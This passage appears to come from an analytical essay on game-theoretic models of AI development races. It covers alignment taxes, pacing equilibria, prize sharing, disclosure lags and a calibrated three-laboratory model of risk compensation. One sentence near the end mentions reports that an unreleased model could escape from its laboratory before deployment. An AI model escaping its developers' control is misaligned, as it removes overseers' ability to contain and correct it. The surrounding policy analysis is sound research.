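So a worse catastrophe matters in a race, because it lowers how much a state must trust its rival before it should pause. In the last two columns, the trust required is inversely proportional to C. A state that considers catastrophe a hundred times as bad as winning is good should pause even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. It should race only if it is nearly certain that its rival will cheat, as the states in Tan's model are.

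The thresholds also depend on what states give up by pausing. At a 15% risk, the stag hunt begins at C = 5.7 in the post's model, against 1.6 for evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model. The whole difference arises because nobody wins the prize during a pause in the post's model, whereas in the other model one of the two states still wins it, but more safely. A state should therefore accept an alignment tax at a level of fear that would not persuade it to give up the technology.

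Setting V = 1.5 and D = 5 in the earlier example gives a case in Tan's suicide region. A state that deploys expects −0.48, and one that lets its rival deploy expects −0.75. If neither deploys, both get 0, an outcome that the paper never compares with the others. Each state should deploy if it expects the other to deploy and wait if it expects the other to wait, which makes this a stag hunt. A larger D widens the suicide region, and so also widens the range in which two states that trusted each other would both wait.

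Tan could reply with the usual logic of preemption games. V rises with time, so deployment eventually becomes worthwhile for a leader even if its rival would wait. Each state then wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier until they are back at the preemption threshold. Tan makes a similar point about monitoring. Reliable inspection calms the race while both sides are far from AGI, but when one gets close, the other may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. An agreement to pause therefore has to settle who deploys when the pause ends, and on what terms.

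The RAND report reaches a related conclusion by repeating its game. In each round, AGI arrives with some fixed probability h, and until then the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. Restraint is stable if

(h / (1 − h)) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

is smaller than the extra interim return from staying at the baseline. Suppose the bracket equals 0.22, so that a single game would be a prisoner's dilemma. With h = 10% an extra return of 0.024 a round is enough, but with h = 50% it has to be 0.22. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, because AI companies usually earn more by releasing better models sooner, in which case the extra return is negative.

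Abraham and colleagues also consider a threat to accelerate forever if the other side ever does. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely in any one round, both countries do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration, and each can detect a breach. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a game that ends in mutual sabotage. Repetition and the possibility of preemptive strikes make it less stable, and conditions for cooperation appear only when risks build up over time.

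### What growing alarm has changed so far

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived C is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the new national AI safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In their essay on the paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, they say that, judging by investment and rhetoric, the major powers still seem to think they have more to gain than to lose by racing.

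Tan looks at nearly the same years and notes that the race sped up just as experts were warning of the danger, as the cancellation effect predicts. This is weak evidence for either side. The polls and letters reflect the fears of the public and of researchers, who don't decide how fast a laboratory or a state goes. The same acceleration would be expected if C didn't matter, or if C mattered but nobody trusted their rivals. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people can call something a race, and act as if it were one, when going fast is not clearly good even for themselves.

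The models also differ on the effects of an accident that frightens everybody without ending the race. Tan expects such a warning shot to change little, and to speed up any developer that thinks it is the safe one. In the other models, developers would need less trust in each other to pause. A public accident might also raise trust, since each side would know that the other had seen it too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whose system failed, because the saviour premium grows after a rival's failure and should shrink after a developer's own.

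### The tolerable tax in months

Suppose two evenly matched developers are in a winner-take-all race where, as before, a three-month lead wins 90% of the time. Each can adopt a measure that removes a 15% risk from its own AI but delays it. Separating the delay from the risk in Roussel and colleagues' formulas gives the largest delay, or alignment tax, that each would accept. This extends their model, as does the last column, where the developer believes its rival's AI carries a 30% risk.

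| Cost of catastrophe, C | Rival also pays the tax | Rival skips it | Rival skips it and seems twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 months | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 1.0 month | 0.8 months |
| 10 | No limit | 2.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 100 | No limit | 4.9 months | 1.5 months |

If the rival also adopts the measure, a developer will keep to it however long it takes once C exceeds 2.3, because even a certain win with a 15% risk of catastrophe is then worse than an even chance of a safe win. If the rival skips the measure, the tolerable tax still rises with C, but slowly. Raising C from 10 to 100 adds less than three months. If luck played no part in the race, the tolerable tax in this case would be zero at every C, which is Tan's result.

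The last column never exceeds 1.5 months for any value of C. A developer that cares only about avoiding catastrophe wants to minimise the total risk from both systems. If it delays by 1.5 months, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%, and the greater chance that the reckless rival wins exactly offsets the risk it removes from its own AI. The developers who fear AI most may therefore accept a tax of only a few weeks if they also fear their rivals most.

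### Sharing the prize

Fear of catastrophe raises the tolerable tax most when the rival also adopts the safety measure. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing raises it whether or not the rival does, because that gap never cancels out. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, halving the gap, W, has the same effect as doubling 1 + C. If C is 2 and the rival skips the measure, halving W raises the tolerable tax between level developers from 1.0 to about 1.6 months.

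In Tan's model, giving the follower a share of the value raises the preemption threshold, and at an equal split neither state has any reason to go first. The share that makes both wait as long as they jointly should is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the earlier example, developers need to share 30% for D = 5 and 47% for D = 50. So the size of the catastrophe determines how much they need to share, even though it has no effect on the race without sharing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that the contest for the prize matters a great deal. In its model of three laboratories, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap between racing and coordinated development, but removing it when the laboratories already take full account of the shared hazard closes only 39%.

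Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, and admits that nobody could post that much. But his formula is for a deposit that the developer forfeits only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned. Under the rule as he describes it, the developer forfeits the deposit for any uncertified deployment, so 2(1 − π)D is enough. With D = 5, that is 1.5 times the investment instead of 10 times. Even so, a state that expects to dominate the world afterwards may be willing to forfeit the deposit.

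Bova and colleagues work out what a windfall clause does in the 2013 model. If each firm pledges a share τ of the prize to causes that it regards as d times as bad as a disaster, with d between 0 and 1, the effective cost of losing is

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If rivals' capabilities are public and a winner without precautions is certain to cause disaster, pledging half the prize raises the tax that a three-month lead supports from 3 months to 4.8 (with e = 1 and d = 0.4). If the firms consider the causes that receive the pledged money worthless, so that d = 1, the pledge has no effect, because it reduces the winner's and the loser's payoffs by the same fraction.

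If firms think skipping precautions carries only a 15% risk, pledging half the prize has no effect. A pledge works only once it brings the effective cost of losing below 0.15, which takes just over 90% of the prize.

The smaller perceived risk also changes who will sign. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, and find that firms are often more willing to join once they know who is ahead. This is plausible when the leader expects disaster. Suppose that e = 1, d = 0.4, the lead is 0.2 and full safety costs 1. Without a clause, the leader can do only a fifth of the safety work, and its expected payoff is 0.2. By pledging 87% of the prize, it can do all of the work and raise its expected payoff to 0.65. But if skipping precautions carries only a 15% risk, its expected payoff without the clause is 0.88. Full safety would then require pledging 98%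 of the prize and reduce that payoff to 0.61, so the leader refuses.

Two firms that don't yet know which of them will lead would still sign in that case. If the winner takes everything, each can expect at most 0.5 without a clause, while a pledge of the whole prize is worth 0.6 to each. Developers who see the risk as moderate should therefore agree on sharing the prize before anyone has a clear lead.

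## Two firms that can slow down at any moment

In most of the models so far, a developer chooses its precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let firms change speed at any moment. They open with Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier, and ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them.

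### A frontier and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so we can measure capability in years of full-speed development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

The more capable firm sets the frontier. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. While it is above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at hazard rate λ. Pausing above the threshold leaves the danger in place until safety catches up.

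A firm's yearly profit is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

with α larger than β. When both firms advance together at full speed, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β. Future profits count for less, at a discount rate r, which has to be larger than α − β.

The alignment tax, t, is the speed a firm gives up. A firm that stays at the threshold moves at speed g instead of 1, so t = 1 − g for as long as the race lasts. At g = 0.5, the firm takes two years to do what it could have done in one.

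### When both firms gain from slowing down

Take two firms that are level, exactly at the threshold, and suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but every year brings a chance λ of losing everything. Per dollar of current yearly profit, each firm is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both stay at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow more slowly but there is no hazard, and each firm is worth

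1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk avoided and the right side is the growth given up. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.05, the hazard has to be at least 0.025, or 2.5% a year. The same condition gives the largest tolerable tax when the rival also bears it, which is λ/(α − β). With the same α − β, a hazard of 1% a year justifies giving up 20% of full speed, and a hazard of 4% justifies giving up 80%.

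If the hazard is below the cutoff, permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that races from a level start can't fall behind, so it always gets at least what joint racing would give it, and that is more than pacing gives. If the hazard is at or above the cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show that the following strategy is an equilibrium:

- **A firm that is behind** races until it draws level.
- **A firm that is ahead** runs to a distance above the threshold that it has chosen, then waits until safety or its rival catches up.
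- **Level firms** race up to the threshold and then stay on it. If they are already above it, they pause until safety arrives, unless they are so far above that waiting costs too much.

If the hazard is constant, the leader either waits at once or never waits. If the hazard rises with distance, the leader may run a little further while the risk is still low and then wait.

The exception for level firms matters in practice. With a 4% hazard, a 10% discount rate and the other numbers above, the paper's formulas imply that level firms will pause for up to 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If safety would take longer than that, they race forever. So firms that would have paced if they had started in time may never slow down if they start late.

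### When racing stops being stable

A firm may expect its rival to race whatever happens. If the two are level, slowing down alone does nothing for safety, as in Tan's model, because the rival then sets the frontier. A leader is in a different position, since it can remove the danger by itself until the rival draws level. But slowing down alone costs it growth at a rate of α, instead of α − β, because the rival keeps gaining on it. Always racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when

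λ > (1 − g)α.

The gap between the two conditions depends on how much of a firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. The table compares two invented races with g = 0.5. In the mild race, a year of progress by one firm raises its own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%. In the fierce race, a year of progress by one firm multiplies its own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 61%. In either race, a year of progress by both firms raises each firm's profit by about 5%.

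| Which strategies are equilibria | Mild race (α = 0.10, β = 0.05) | Fierce race (α = 1, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Hazard below 2.5% a year | Hazard below 2.5% a year |
| Racing and pacing | 2.5% to 5% | 2.5% to 50% |
| Pacing only | Above 5% | Above 50% |

The fierce race is the closest this model comes to winner-take-all. If both firms slow down, each loses no more than in the mild race, because progress by both firms mostly cancels out, but a firm that slows down alone loses ten times as much. So firms in a fierce race may still accept a large tax, but whether they do depends almost entirely on what each expects of the other.

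In the mild race with a 4% hazard, a leader that is on the threshold and one year ahead is worth 12.7 years of its current profit if it paces and its rival starts pacing once it draws level. The leader is worth 11.1 years if it races, and 10.9 if it paces until the rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing. Pacing therefore risks about 0.2 years of profit for a possible gain of about 1.6, so modest trust that the rival will join in would be enough to make it worthwhile.

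When both strategies are equilibria, a longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, so it has no reason to slow down, and the leader has to give up its whole lead before mutual pacing begins. At a 4% hazard, the leader accepts this if its lead is under 5.5 years in the mild race, but only if it is under about 2.3 months in the fierce race. In the 2013 model, a larger lead always supports a larger tax because the leader has no other use for any lead beyond what it needs to win, whereas in this model a lead earns money every day.

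### What faster safety progress does

When safety progresses faster, a firm on the threshold gives up less speed by pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the mild race's two cutoffs from 2.5% and 5% to 0.5% and 1%. Both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress would end racing at any given hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh get a different result when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. The smaller sacrifice from pacing still matters more, but only up to a point. In the mild race with a 10% discount rate and g = 0.5, pacing becomes an equilibrium when each year of distance adds about 0.47 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and racing stops being one at about 1.3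 points. As g approaches 1, these figures fall to 0.25 and 0.5. If each year of distance adds less than 0.5 points, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances. Racing does less harm when safety advances quickly, though, because the frontier stays close to the threshold.

### The threat to race later

The firms can also support restraint by threatening to race forever if either ever leaves the threshold, the kind of threat that Abraham and colleagues considered. The threat works only if each firm believes its rival would carry it out, which is easiest to believe when racing is itself an equilibrium. So in the middle region, the fear of ending up in a race can also keep both firms at the threshold.

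Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing can then last if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing at every later level of capability. If racing would be worth more at even one later level, such as the last step before one firm could take the whole market, permanent pacing is ruled out from the start. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, they race in every equilibrium because no threat can deter them.

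Cooperation between the firms is not always safe either. In the fierce race, both firms can do better by taking turns than by pacing, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Each gets a long spell of high profits, and the public bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### When a rival's newest model is hidden

All of this assumes each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up. AI laboratories use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only at deployment, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

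A firm that breaks the pace can now race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), or three months if the lag is six months and g = 0.5. The rival can start racing in response, but both firms then move at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until disaster strikes. With a constant hazard, breaking the pace is worth

B(L) = (1 − exp(−pL))/p + exp(−pL)/q,

where p = r + λ − α + gβ and q = r + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit before the rival notices, and the second is the profit afterwards. Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no larger than the value of pacing. Because B(L) rises with L, there is a longest lag that a given tax can survive.

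The same condition gives the largest tax that can survive a given lag. The table shows this maximum for the two invented races, with a 4% hazard and a 10% discount rate.

| Lag before a rival sees a new model | Tolerable tax, mild race | Tolerable tax, fierce race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% of full speed | 80% of full speed |
| 1 month | 79% | 70% |
| 3 months | 78% | 57% |
| 6 months | 77% | 46% |
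| 12 months | 74% | 33% |

As the lag grows, the tolerable tax falls from λ/(α − β) towards λ/α, the largest tax a firm would accept if its rival never responded. This limit is 40% in the mild race and 4% in the fierce one. Secrecy therefore does little harm when a lead is worth little, but a great deal when the race is close to winner-take-all.

In the one-shot models, knowing that a rival was close could make a race more dangerous, but here seeing the rival's progress helps because a firm can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems.

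METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival deciding whether to race would have to take the conclusions largely on trust. The redactions had a legitimate purpose, because details that prove how fast a laboratory is moving may also help others catch up.

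*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. This reveals less about methods, and it could expose a shift towards capability research before the resulting model exists.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* goes further and proposes restricting laboratories to publicly released models in their own research. Brinton estimates from METR's chart that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about 5 points on a capability index for much of 2026. The proposal would shrink that gap, but it could also push laboratories to release models sooner. Long testing before release, a common safety measure, lengthens the lag unless the laboratory tells its rivals about the model first.

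### When stopping is final, and when a pause wears out

A lag does more damage if a firm that stops can't start again, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes. In that model the danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. When the risk is high, each firm wants both to stop but would rather wait until it sees the other stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but they overshoot, by less when the average delay is shorter.

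Faster detection can also discourage stopping when each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will soon see this and follow. An inspection scheme that is only somewhat faster than rumour could therefore do harm.

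*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind a leader that has paused. In this model, slow detection becomes more dangerous as the pause goes on. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism applies to any pause during which hardware keeps improving.

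### How far the result reaches

With more than two firms, a single firm that keeps racing sets the frontier for all the others. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* on how far firms go holds for any number of firms, provided each sees at once when another stops. They don't extend the pacing equilibrium in the same way.

In the model, the safety threshold also rises at the same speed, g, whatever the firms do. If pacing firms moved staff and computing power into safety research, g would rise and the tax would shrink. In Gan's example, matched safety research by both countries extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. But slowing the frontier could also slow safety research, if researchers need strong models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Amodei's argument that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a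 few years ago. The firms also have to agree on where the threshold is, or one firm's pacing will look like racing to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, and point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Extending their constant-hazard formula gives a rough idea of how much. If a firm regards that harm as an extra loss k times the value of its own business, and the loss grows in step with profits, the hazard at which pacing pays falls to

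(1 − g)(α − β) / (1 + k).

At k = 9, that is 0.25% a year instead of 2.5%. The version with a lag leaves out a different harm, because it assumes that a hidden model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. Some reports about unreleased systems suggest that a model could escape from the laboratory, which would make it dangerous before deployment.

The model's most serious omission for a winner-take-all race is a finish line. A firm that cheats in this model keeps its lead, but its rival survives and can make the rest of the race dangerous for both. If a lead of L(1 − g) were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, the rival could not carry out its threat. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, pacing by threat therefore works only if both firms believe that a three-month lead would not decide the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include a finish, and in their model firms in a large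 enough market race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

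## The price of a month's delay in a calibrated race, and what cheaper safety buys

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a race with a finish and a prize, whereas nobody ever wins in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It measures delay in months. Three laboratories go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

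If all three laboratories put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three businesses. Halving that share to 25% adds only about four months, partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

### What a month of delay buys

In the model, running a capable system adds risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%.

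Delay therefore lowers risk because laboratories know more when they reach each level, but raises it because they spend more months at each level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a perfectly coordinated industry would have no reason to slow down.

Gan calls the total hazard over the whole period H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if every laboratory takes one month longer. At a 50% research share, V is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month, so a one-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. V gets smaller as laboratories slow down, because less hazard is left to remove.

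### What a racing laboratory requires

Suppose each laboratory's business is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner of the race gets an additional prize of 3. Three evenly matched laboratories each have a one-third chance of the prize, so each expects 2 if there is no catastrophe. Now suppose only one of them delays by a month.

A month's delay reduces the laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25%, because money that arrives later is worth less. It also lowers the laboratory's chance of winning. Gan uses the same logistic contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness, κ, of 0.075 per month. In that contest, the chance falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which reduces the expected payoff of 2 by about 0.05, or 2.5%. To be worthwhile, the delay therefore has to raise the laboratory's chance of survival by at least 2.75% in relative terms.

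But one laboratory's delay makes only its own system safer, and that system accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. The gain is therefore V/3, and V has to be at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. For N laboratories, with a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, the condition is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

or, after multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

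With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle has these parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard to the other laboratories that this one doesn't count | (N − 1)r | 0.5 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory requires a V of only 0.25%, while racing requires a V 33 times as high. Under the rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard.

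This split assigns most of the hurdle to the contest, but two thirds of the contest's 7.5% arises only because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others. A laboratory that counted all of that danger and still competed for the prize would face a hurdle of 2.75%. The two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which cause one removes first.

### How long the laboratories take

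A laboratory that gave no compute to customers could put 95% of its compute into capability research and finish in 14.6 months. Laboratories in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so any additional time is a delay they accept for safety. The last column below subtracts 14.6 months from each result to give the alignment tax that survives.

| Race | Research share | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe | Tax in months |
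|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% | 3 |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 28 | 53% | 13 |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 0 |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% | 15 |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 0 |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 40 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 54 |

Small changes to the race have a large effect on the tolerable tax. Adding a fourth laboratory reduces it to zero. In the 2013 model, the number of rivals made no difference once the lead was known, but here each extra rival adds competition for the prize, and each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. Gan also tries a version in which every additional laboratory brings its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total. Laboratories then do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises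 in every case up to five laboratories.

A decisiveness (κ) of 0.075 a month is also low. At that value, a three-month lead over one rival would win 56% of the time, whereas the earlier examples in months assumed 90%. Gan's three laboratories accept a three-month tax in a race where luck matters a great deal, but they would reject it if κ doubled to 0.15.

The same thing happens if the winner takes everything, so that a losing business is worth nothing (π = 1), and κ is unchanged. The hurdle rises to 15.8%, and the laboratories go as fast as they can while expecting an 81% chance of catastrophe. They do this because they end up with nothing whether they lose or a catastrophe occurs. Gan does not model any other reason for them to avoid catastrophe, such as concern for people outside the industry.

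A common rule that stretches 18 months to 69 is hard to imagine in practice, and foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out, would make it harder. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes something in this range. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every company to 5% lengthens the period to 33 months and lowers the risk to 40%, even without extra safety research.

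### Restraint by one laboratory, and by pledge

If one laboratory alone slows to the 0.06% research share, its two rivals slow too, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the laboratory cuts its research share only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, a similar proportion (30%) of the reduction a common 10% share would achieve.

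By the paper's formulas, the larger sacrifice reduces the slowing laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even with the lower risk included, while each rival's doubles. So a single careful laboratory can make the world considerably safer in this model, but it has to accept a lower expected payoff.

Rivals don't always respond to one laboratory's restraint by slowing down. When the prize is small compared with the value of the business, a little restraint makes them speed up. Gan's main example is exactly on the border between the two responses.

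Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, even though the rule would more than triple each laboratory's expected payoff. If two laboratories kept the pledge and the third went back to 50%, the third would win the prize about 96% of the time, and its expected payoff would be about 40% higher than if it had kept its word. This result depends partly on the assumption that each laboratory chooses its speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible because firms can watch each other and respond.

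Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model every laboratory faces the same hurdle as before and the race doesn't slow.

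The accord could still lower the risk if its audits led companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger drop than when one laboratory almost stops its capability research. In the model, the laboratories also raise their research share to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. If they kept their old speed instead, the risk would be about 46% by the model's formulas. The accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so these figures describe what a much more demanding agreement might do.

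### If everyone published everything

Gan finds one other way to slow the race as much as a common rule does. If every laboratory has to publish each capability finding immediately, they all work from a single shared frontier. No laboratory can get ahead, so extra research doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. Its research also makes every laboratory's systems, including its own, more dangerous in the same proportion as it makes them arrive earlier. Each laboratory therefore weighs the whole hazard against discounting alone, and its hurdle is r, as under the common rule.

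Evenly matched laboratories are the most careful in this model, because no amount of effort can win them the race. In the 2013 model they were the most reckless, because the smallest cut in safety was enough to win. How much risk a developer takes therefore depends on whether it can get ahead, not on how close the race is.

Full and immediate publication would be hard to achieve. If a laboratory delays publishing its findings, it has a lead until they come out, and part of the race returns. Each laboratory would also gain by keeping its best results private, so someone would have to enforce the rule. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse them, and the model includes neither group.

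### How much of the result is an assumption

The most important inputs come from an example by AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the three companies, the 75% risk and an estimate that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40%. It offered these "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan assigns the 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, which alone nearly determines the price of a month's delay. Going from 75% to 40% lowers H from 1.39 to 0.51, or by 7.3% a month over twelve months, close to the 8.3% in the model.

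Gan infers the strength of the contest from what the other inputs leave unexplained. Gan assumes that racing laboratories would put 50% of their compute into capability research and calculates that a month is worth 8.3% at that speed. Discounting and uncounted hazard explain only 0.75%, so the other 7.5% has to come from the contest. The result is an estimate of how strong competition for the prize would have to be if laboratories went this fast while believing in a 75% risk, and it doesn't establish that competition makes them go this fast.

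Laboratories that believed the risk was lower would need less pressure from the contest. If they put the risk at 25%, a month is worth only 1.7% at the same speed, and the contest has to supply about 1% instead of 7.5%. Below about 12%, the contest doesn't have to supply anything, because discounting and uncounted hazard would already push the laboratories past a 50% research share. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use is just above that limit. Fast development could therefore reflect either a fierce contest among companies that are very worried about the risk or a mild contest among companies that aren't very worried. Lowering the stakes would help a lot in the first case but little in the second.

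Another error arises because laboratories in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so the fit attributes to caution all the compute they withhold from capability research. If the revenue that real laboratories earn from customers explains part of their restraint, the contest must be stronger than the fitted value, and the safety tax they accept must be smaller than three months.

The laboratories' choice also depends on the length of takeoff. If the period at a 50% research share lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads them to choose that share. With κ at 0.075, they go at full speed if the period is 9 or 12 months and choose a 33% share if it is 36 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so rushing through it avoids more exposure, which weakens the case for delay.

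Finally, Gan fixes the amount of safety research. Laboratories that could choose it freely would move all their customers' compute into safety, because customers are worth nothing to them in the model. The share therefore has to be fixed, but fixing it makes the model of little use for studying the most common form of alignment tax, the money and compute that a developer spends on safety while going at its usual speed.

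### When safety research becomes more productive

So far, we have treated the alignment tax as fixed. Many researchers hope to escape the problem by lowering it, through better monitoring or training methods that provide the same safety with fewer resources. Whether this works depends on how developers use the resources they save. People who feel safer often take more risks, for instance by driving faster when they wear a seat belt. Economists call this risk compensation, and developers in a race have a particular reason to do it.

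Gan tests this by changing how much laboratories learn from each month of safety research, keeping everything else as before. The second column gives the risk if they kept their research share at 50%, and the fourth gives the risk at the share they choose.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at a 50% share | Share they choose | Resulting risk | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | – |
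| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

When safety research improves, the laboratories speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The rest remains, so better safety research is clearly worth having in this model. The first row shows that the laboratories also speed up when safety research goes badly, because a month of delay then teaches them too little to be worth the wait.

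Developers don't always compensate in this way. In the 2013 model, a leader whose advantage is too small for full safety gives up none of the benefit when safety slows development less. The same is true of two evenly matched developers in the version with luck.

The two models differ in how much another month of safety work is worth after the improvement. In the 2013 model, safety rises in proportion to the work done. If a developer has done three months of work, a fourth month raises its chance of a good outcome by a third, whether full safety takes a year or six months. The improvement therefore does not change the proportional benefit of the extra month. In Gan's model, safety work removes part of the remaining danger, so another month removes less once earlier work has removed most of it. On this reading, developers should keep nearly all the benefit of the improvement as added safety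 while their systems are very unsafe, and start to trade it for speed as the systems become safer.

### Developers with no room to go faster

Researchers have studied risk compensation in AI races mainly with the safety-performance tradeoff model. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) published an interactive version, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers discover and share a cheap way to align most AI systems, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before.

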